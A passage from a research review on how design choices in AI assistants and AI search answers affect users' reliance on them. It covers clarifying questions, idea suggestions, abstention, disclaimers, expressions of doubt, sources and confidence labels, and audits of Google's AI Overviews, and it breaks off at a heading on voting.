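- Questions: it used facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields to prompt alternatives, and then asked questions about the idea that the participant had picked.
- Rewriting: it turned a first idea of no more than ten words into a full one, which the participant could edit.

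Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness.

| Help from the LLM | Idea quality | Feeling that the idea is one's own (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57.4 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 5.03 | 40.9 |

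Only questions and rewriting improved the ideas significantly compared with no help. The paper's abstract attributes better ideas to "human-led" help, but that category includes suggestions, which had no clear effect. Suggestions come closest to what an idea generator offers, and they took about as much effort as questions. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students. Compared with no help, suggestions had a negligible effect on quality (d = 0.04), while questions (d = 0.49) and rewriting (d = 0.50) had moderate effects.

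The researchers also read 20 conversations from each version of the first experiment. When the LLM gave suggestions, 25% of the people in the sample didn't develop their idea any further, and 55% added only minor details, often ones the LLM had already proposed. When the LLM asked questions, everyone in the sample developed their idea substantially or moved on to a somewhat new one. For example, one person had thought of using car cameras for video calls. After the LLM mentioned that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a personal security system.

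A question that needs an answer therefore seems to prompt more thought than a list of options does. But the highest-rated ideas in the first experiment were the rewritten ones, which 90% of people in the sample accepted. Brainstorming has no wrong answers to catch, so the experiment couldn't test whether questions would protect people from an AI's mistakes.

### Questions that make people less careful

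Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that such questions made people check the answer less, even though consulting the user first may seem closer to what an idea generator does.

The 180 participants each handled three everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York, with three strict requirements per task. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the chatbot replied. The researchers had prepared the replies so that each participant received one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the chatbot might ask whether people wanted to install the lock themselves and respect their answer, but then propose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the instructions required installation within one week.

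| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty replies by similar amounts, so people relied on the chatbot more but were no better at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies now matched preferences that people who weren't asked questions had no chance to state. But that doesn't justify accepting more replies that broke a requirement.

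People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the chatbot understood them better, although their general trust in it did not change significantly. People accepted 60% of faulty replies when the mistake concerned something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. When a chatbot asks about part of a plan, people may think it has taken care of that part.

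These questions are about what the user wants, whereas others prompt the user to examine a claim. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an LLM's answer. A developer who wants users to be more careful should therefore not assume that every question will help.

### Advising less often

An AI can also withhold advice on some questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got advice every time. The other group got no advice on two decisions and was told that the AI gave advice only when it was likely to help. Both groups then got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option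 the AI recommended.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the advice after the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% when it had always given advice. Everyone else accepted 68.1% when it had sometimes been silent and 73.4% when it had always given advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), but the researchers found no sign that it depended on how well people actually chose.

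Wolczynski and colleagues argue that self-rated experts get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment. Those whose AI was sometimes silent did report less mental effort (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). But the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

The AI stayed silent on randomly chosen decisions, and its advice was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at choosing when to follow it. It does show that an AI can gain influence over confident users by seeming more selective. That influence would be useful if the AI stayed silent when it was likely to be wrong, but risky if it only appeared to do so.

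Giving information without a recommendation can have a similar effect. In Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues' *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (2026), 397 people described their ideal partner for two games by dividing 100 points among competence, trustworthiness, sociability and attractiveness. They could revise their division after seeing an AI's recommended division, a recommended division with an explanation, or a hint about which traits mattered.

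In a game that required problem-solving, 27.1% of people followed the plain recommendation, 33.3% followed the explained one and 44.2% followed the hint. In a game that required trust, the kind of help made no significant difference. Even the first result is doubtful, because the researchers measured reliance on hints differently. People counted as following a recommendation if their numbers were close to the AI's, but they only had to rank most of the traits in the same order to count as following a hint.

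Participants rated the AI's intelligence at 5.84 out of 7 when it gave hints and 5.19 when it only made recommendations, but the hints did not make them feel freer to decide for themselves. Leaving the choice to the user may therefore make an AI seem more authoritative.

### Whether users can judge the options

Options protect users from an AI's mistakes only if users can tell which option is better. In Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence about one house pointed to a medium price, but its true price was high. Every participant who saw evidence on all three prices and explained their choice chose medium. More options can't help much if the same faulty model supplies the evidence for each.

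People may also miss mistakes they have the means to catch. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one reply that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six noticed the broken requirement and only one noticed the factual error. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. Yet even without clarifying questions, they accepted 39% of faulty replies unchanged.

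Options might be more useful to experts. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel suspect that their participants gained little from suggestions partly because evaluating them takes some knowledge of the field. Miller also seems to assume a user who knows the subject, but both tests of the proposal used members of the public. A doctor could probably do more than a patient with evidence for and against three diagnoses, but neither experiment tested this.

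## Disclaimers and expressions of doubt

Warning users that an AI may be wrong takes one sentence, which is much less work than redesigning the AI to offer options. The warning can be a fixed notice beside the chat window or a disclaimer that the model writes into its reply. The model can also express doubt about a particular answer, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but". In each case the user still gets a single answer, as they would from an answer engine, but with a reminder to judge it.

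### How common disclaimers are

LLMs now rarely include disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 LLMs 500 common questions, three times each. They tested all the models in early 2025 and grouped them by year of release. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

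For these figures, the researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "Consult your physician" did not count, because it doesn't mention the model's own limits. The researchers also queried the models directly instead of through the companies' apps, so they would have missed any fixed notice on the screen.

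Even GPT-3.5 Turbo did not warn people consistently. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety. For medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but its figures for the four 2025 models average about 10% because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

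The results are almost the opposite for advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four LLMs in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Reis put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale and scored each reply by the strongest advice in it, so a reply containing both counted as a referral. The two studies don't show whether referrals have replaced disclaimers, because Sharma and colleagues didn't count referrals in the older models.

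The referrals became more urgent as the cases did. All but 4 of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions at least plainly told the person to see a doctor, and only 15 of the 213 replies that urged immediate help concerned low-urgency questions. But most low-urgency questions also drew plain advice to see a doctor, although the human raters thought online advice was enough to begin with. Being urged to get immediate help is therefore a much better sign that a user needs a doctor than simply being told to see one, which indicates little.

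A newer and much larger study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Of these answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The disclaimer rate varied widely between models. Twenty-one included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Disclaimers were also more common in answers to lay people (14%) than to clinicians (6%).

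How often chatbots include disclaimers also depends on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested chatbots on low back pain. Health disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 included one in every answer to a written question and in none of its answers about images.

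### Whether a general warning changes decisions

The most direct test of ChatGPT's standard notice found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with signs of two illnesses. For each case, the students chose one of two diagnoses, read an argument for the other attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see the warning.

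Kıyak and colleagues interpret this as a floor effect, meaning that the students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The students' average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 found in earlier experiments with advisers.

That is plausible, but 15% is not zero. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the rate of switching or doubled it. Familiarity is another possible explanation, because many of the students, including those who didn't see the notice in the experiment, had probably read it in ChatGPT many times. Because every case fitted both diagnoses, the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

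In Bo and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans, people followed over half of the bad advice when it came without a warning, which left more room for an effect. Good and bad advice were about equally common. The researchers tested plain advice, advice with a disclaimer reminding people to verify it, advice that left the answer unstated, and advice that highlighted in red the words the LLM had given a low probability as it wrote them.

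The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, "followed" means moving more than halfway to the advice. The ratio is the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed, so a ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often.

| Form of advice | LSAT: good | LSAT: bad | Ratio | Jars: good | Jars: bad | Ratio |
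|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

Only the disclaimer on the LSAT questions improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, counting three definitions of "followed" for the jars. If no intervention had any effect, 12 comparisons would still produce an average of 0.6 false positives at the usual 0.05 threshold. No intervention significantly changed the share of correct final answers on the LSAT questions compared with plain advice.

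If the effect is real, it may differ between the tasks because of what people could check. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to look anything up, so a reminder to verify could only make them think again. That can help with an LSAT question, where the flaw in a bad argument is on the page, but not with a jar of beans, because those in the middle are hidden.

Highlighting lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, perhaps because the red marks were hard to interpret, since an improbable word isn't necessarily false. Relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, people looking at jars spent nearly twice as long on advice that left the answer unstated as others did on plain advice. The disclaimer added little time.

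The disclaimer also had a useful effect on confidence. Across all four forms, people gained more confidence in their LSAT answers after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. Only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice (p = 0.04).

Other evidence on general warnings is mixed. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect on how people viewed AI-generated content. Reis also cites Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary's *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), a voice assistant experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. This may be partly because "contact a professional" is a clearer instruction than "check important info".

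### Doubt about a particular answer

Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" express doubt about a particular answer rather than about AI in general. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases with 404 people who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictitious AI search engine, whose answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and lightly edited. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but"). Participants could look up anything they liked.

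| Help | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller, non-significant effects. The wording may matter because it changes why people think the AI is unsure. When asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed the question or the available information.

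The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It seems to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. Unlike general distrust, a search can confirm a right answer as well as expose a wrong one.

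The AI's expressions of doubt may also have made people more careful with all of its answers. In the first-person group, accuracy was nearly the same whether the AI expressed doubt about an answer (75.7%) or not (73.6%), and both were well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw doubt.

Doubt expressed at random would not help users of a much more accurate AI, however. In the first-person group, doubt lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random doubt would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The exact threshold is not reliable, because the figures come from an exploratory analysis. But the more accurate an AI becomes, the more its expressions of doubt need to coincide with its mistakes.

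First-person doubt also had a commercial drawback, because people who saw it were less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without doubt). A few thought the AI was trying to avoid blame. Even with the doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, 92.9% of whom searched the internet. But the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, so this comparison is a poor guide to whether people should use today's products.

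### Sources, explanations and confidence labels

A product can give users something to check instead of expressing doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with prepared answers from a fictitious LLM. The study varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included three links to sources.

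| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good warning should. But people agreed with wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources almost as often as with wrong answers that had neither, so a fluent explanation can undo most of the protection that sources give. This is a problem for any design that relies on explanations to help users judge answers, including an idea generator that explains each suggestion.

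Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some people took missing links as a bad sign, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for that reason. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% of the time when they didn't, though this may be because careful people open more sources. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Worse links could mislead users who treat the presence of links as a sign of quality.

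Sources also made people more confident in their answers when the LLM was wrong (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 with nothing added). Someone who accepts a wrong answer despite the links may therefore be harder to correct later.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time) than when they were consistent (83.3%). Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

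Another approach is to label each answer with the AI's confidence. In the largest of these experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence rating, written as a word, a percentage or a sentence, and some showed sources.

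The confidence labels had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so whether an answer was right had a similarly small effect. Participants made no decision based on the answer, so the experiment measured opinions and not reliance.

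Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This doesn't count against indicators, which are meant to help people who don't yet know. But trust fell further when a wrong answer had been rated high-confidence, so a company that adds ratings has a reason to make them accurate.

Confidence ratings are also ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

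### Skepticism, checking and reliance

A warning can fail at any of the three steps that Blanchard and colleagues distinguish: suspecting an error, checking the answer and acting on the result. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or checking directly. When a warning does not change people's decisions, researchers therefore seldom know at which step it failed.

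Making people more skeptical of AI often doesn't reduce its influence on them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in an LLM's answers about research papers. They trusted the LLM less than when they used an ordinary interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Time pressure may have kept some of them from editing the LLM's answers, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from Spearing and colleagues, in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

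Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. The review cites experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. In all three fields tested, these descriptions helped people detect the AI's errors and choose when to rely on it.

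A specific warning would help the person with numb fingers more than a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which gives them nothing to act on. If the developer knew that the chatbot often blamed the elbow without asking about neck pain, and warned users about it, the person would know what to consider. They could still rely on the chatbot for questions it handles well.

There is still little evidence for specific warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared an error-prone subject with a safer one, so it is unclear whether people would check answers less on the safer subject and more on the error-prone one. Developers also have to find each new model's weaknesses before they can describe them.

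Other parts of a product, such as its advertising, can weaken both disclaimers and expressions of doubt. Blanchard and colleagues note that the company posting a disclaimer also advertises the AI, and that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked.

### Habituation and the case for dropping routine warnings

In most of these experiments, people saw a warning a few times in one session, whereas a regular user may see the same notice every day. People who keep hearing false alarms learn to ignore them, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users, and that varying it or showing it only when errors are likely might keep it effective for longer, but they did not test this. Four years earlier, in 2021, Bickmore and colleagues had called for long-term studies of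 how people react to warnings.

If an AI is accurate, a warning on every answer is nearly always a false alarm, and most people will sensibly stop heeding it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 14 said they always checked the AI's answers.

The best argument for dropping routine warnings is that they add words to every reply, don't tell users which replies to check, and may get people used to skipping warnings, including the ones that matter. Disclaimers that appear on only some answers are no better if their placement is unrelated to risk. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

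Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a professional. Reis likewise calls a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for a medical answer. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), which they regard as a safety concern. This pattern could equally be reasonable, since a more accurate model has fewer errors to warn about.

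Neither side has direct evidence, because none of these studies removed a familiar warning and tracked what people did over the next few months. A short fixed notice barely inconveniences users, may help newcomers and may have some legal value, so there is little reason to remove it. There is a stronger case for cutting routine disclaimers from the replies themselves, especially where they push a more useful instruction, such as when to call an ambulance, further down the page.

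Replacing disclaimers on every answer with selective warnings also carries a risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the AI attaches a warning to 200 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones. One warning in five is now justified, instead of one in 20, so users have more reason to check the answers that carry one. But ten wrong answers carry no warning, and users may trust those more than if the AI had never given any warnings. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that if an AI was very confident, she would assume it had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

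## AI answers in web search

Google has presented LLMs as both idea generators and authorities. In 2023 it launched the chatbot Bard as a collaborator for working on ideas, and a year later it began placing AI-written answers above its search results.

### From collaborator to answer engine

Before Bard's public release, the head of the project told employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", according to *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023). When Bard opened to the public that March, two Google vice presidents called it "an early experiment that lets you collaborate with generative AI" in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023).

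Bard's marketing, disclaimer and output format presented it as an idea generator. Users could often choose between several drafts of a reply to "pick the best starting point for you", and could check a reply by using the "Google it" button to open a search. A pop-up warned that Bard would not always get everything right, and the launch post showed one of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. However, the model's tone did not fit this presentation, because LLMs can give false information "while presenting it confidently", as Hsiao and Collins acknowledged.

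Microsoft mixed the roles of idea generator and authority. It marketed its new Bing as a "copilot for the web", which suggests an assistant, but Bing Chat answered from web pages it looked up. Bard did not look anything up at launch, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023). Perplexity, a start-up founded in 2022, calls its product an "answer engine".

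Google moved towards presenting search as an authority in stages. AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an experiment that people could choose to join, and in March 2024 Google tested them on some users who had not joined, according to MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches*. Google launched them for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Reid (2024), Google's head of search, announced them in *Generative AI in Search*, promising that "Search will do the work for you". At the launch event she said, "All you need to do is just ask", according to The Week's *Google unveils 'AI overviews' atop search results*. Her post also promised a results page that would "brainstorm with you" about things like recipes, so Google was still presenting search as a source of ideas too. But it put the AI answer at the top of the ordinary results page, where people would see it without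 having chosen to use a chatbot.

Comparing the harm done by Bard and AI Overviews can't isolate the effect of the role, because the products differed in too many other ways. People had to sign up for Bard, whereas Google expected AI Overviews to reach hundreds of millions of people in their first week. Bard ran on a lightweight version of an LLM called LaMDA and worked without search results, while AI Overviews ran on a version of Gemini customized for search.

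### The errors of May 2024

Within about two weeks of the launch of AI Overviews, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Google (2024) explained that the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, and almost no serious page dealt with it. Advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza came from a discussion forum. In a few cases, the system had misread a web page.

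The screenshots don't show how common such errors were, because many were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and some people seemed to be typing nonsensical questions to provoke mistakes. Google's figures don't show it either. Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, but those policies cover content such as harmful or obscene material, so an ordinary factual error might not count. It also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts it already showed in search results, but it did not say how accurate those were.

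Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It restricted when they appear, especially for nonsensical queries, and limited their use of satire and of posts by ordinary users. None of the changes it described made the summaries more tentative or gave people alternatives to compare. Google had asked Bard's users to catch mistakes, but it took more responsibility for catching them itself with AI Overviews. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

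Presenting AI answers more tentatively would probably have made little difference to the most famous errors, such as the advice to eat rocks, because few people would have believed them anyway. Absurd errors spread because readers notice them. A wrong but plausible figure is more likely to mislead readers and less likely to be noticed and shared.

### Health answers that lacked context

The Guardian reported errors of this less visible kind in January 2026. People who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got an AI Overview with "masses of numbers, little context" and no allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Someone with liver disease might compare their results with those numbers, conclude they were healthy and put off seeing a doctor.

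IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google withdrew the summaries for two such queries, but slightly reworded versions could still bring up an AI Overview. Google also said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found many of them "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites. That finding is compatible with the criticism, because a range can match a reputable page and still be the wrong one for a particular reader. An idea generator might have avoided the problem by prompting readers for their age and sex, or by listing reasons why a result within the range could still need attention.

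A month later, The Guardian examined Google's claim that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory found no disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. According to the version in the Irish Examiner, readers had to click "Show more" and go to the end to find the warning, which was in smaller, lighter type. Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher behind the chatbot experiment on expectations, told Gregory that disclaimers disrupt "automatic trust".

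The experiments on general warnings only weakly support that claim, so moving the same notice to the top might achieve little. Adding the missing fact that normal ranges for liver tests vary with age and sex would have been more useful.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited AI Overviews by running 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They took the searches from Google's public list of trending queries and used a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Half the queries were about sport, so the overall rate is a poor guide to everyday searching.

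The researchers then had an LLM split the AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

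The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The average AI Overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of the Overviews checked had at least one claim that lacked support. Two people reviewed 100 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the LLM had overstated the support for the claim.

Unsupported claims may still be true. For example, one AI Overview stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. Weather forecasts often failed the check because the cited page had changed by the time Xu and colleagues collected it. They also didn't read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

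A claim can be false even when its source supports it. The 2024 answer about eating rocks accurately reflected its satirical source, so checking it against that source would probably not have caught the error.

Health claims were supported more often than claims in any other category, at 94.8%. But there were only 278 health queries, all taken from trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test in September 2026, with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Half the questions were more than 30 words long. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and about one in ten of those Overviews cited no source. For high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, more than one in six Overviews cited no source.

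Agnoli and colleagues estimate that, when they could check a statement against its cited page, the page supported it 56.7% of the time (confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), far below the 89% in the earlier audit. The questions were more complex and different software checked the claims, so the gap doesn't show that AI Overviews got worse between April and September, but it does mean that "one claim in nine" is not a fixed error rate for the product.

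Agnoli and colleagues also used an LLM to grade the answers against the physicians' criteria. The criteria named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the AI Overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. The answers did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% referred people to care with appropriate urgency.

AI Overviews that stuck closely to their sources were no more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.01). One likely reason is that missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost. A reader who checks every sentence against its link won't discover what the answer left out. Links made people more discerning in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, but most of those links led to accurate information about a single factual question. Links may be less helpful to someone with a complicated medical problem.

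The harm an AI answer does also depends on what people would have read instead. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all first-page links. But searchers tend to read from the top, and the first three links scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews' sources (0.753 against 0.736). Agnoli and colleagues likewise found the top results slightly better on four of six measures of quality. The cited sources seem to be about as good as the ones people would have clicked on, so the main risk is in how the AI summarizes them.

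The form of the AI product may matter too. In August 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how well different products countered false stories spread by foreign states. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did better than ordinary search results and AI summaries did worse, although the summaries still countered the stories most of the time. Chatbots and AI summaries both give direct answers, so offering options doesn't explain the difference between them.

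### Experiments with people searching

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) measured readers' decisions, while audits cover only what an AI writes. In the study, 90 Americans each made five choices between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some participants used an ordinary search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose.

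The first four choices involved popular models that the LLM handled well. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the LLM often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Ordinary search | LLM search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
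| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the first four choices was small enough to be due to chance, unlike the one on the fifth. Thirty people made only one LLM search for the fifth choice, and all 30 picked the car that the answer favoured, which was the wrong one for 23 of them. Nobody who saw the wrong cargo figure searched for it again. People rated the LLM's results as no less reliable than the search engine's, even though many had just been misled.

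Whether the LLM tool was worse overall depends on how often it made such mistakes. If one choice in 20 is like the fifth and the two tools are equally accurate on the rest, people using the LLM would make about two more mistakes over 100 choices and save three hours. Many people would accept that for small purchases, though perhaps not for a car.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an LLM tool, and some saw red highlighting on figures to which the model had assigned a low probability. On a difficult choice, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also showed high-confidence figures in green. The improvement came largely from people who saw red and searched again.

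Highlighting was much less helpful in Bo and colleagues' study of LSAT questions and jars of beans. Spatharioti and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions, because the LLM had the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult choice. Red highlighting therefore usually marked a real mistake, which a second search would correct. To get the same benefit, a search product would need equally well-placed warnings and a better answer available.

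These experiments used very old models, and the LLM tool differed from the search engine in ways other than its role. For example, it gave no links, so people had no convenient way to check its answers. Today's AI search products provide links, but people seem to use them less than ordinary results. Xu and colleagues describe a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. People were no more satisfied with their searches.

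When people click less, they have fewer chances to notice an error, but they also save time if the answer is right, so clicks alone can't show whether they relied on AI Overviews too much. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. This is closer to a measure of reliance, although attitudes can shift towards well-founded views as well as mistaken ones.

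None of these studies showed people the same search results both as a single answer and as a set of possibilities. Google could run that experiment on its own results page, with far more people than any academic study.

### Wrong answers about voting

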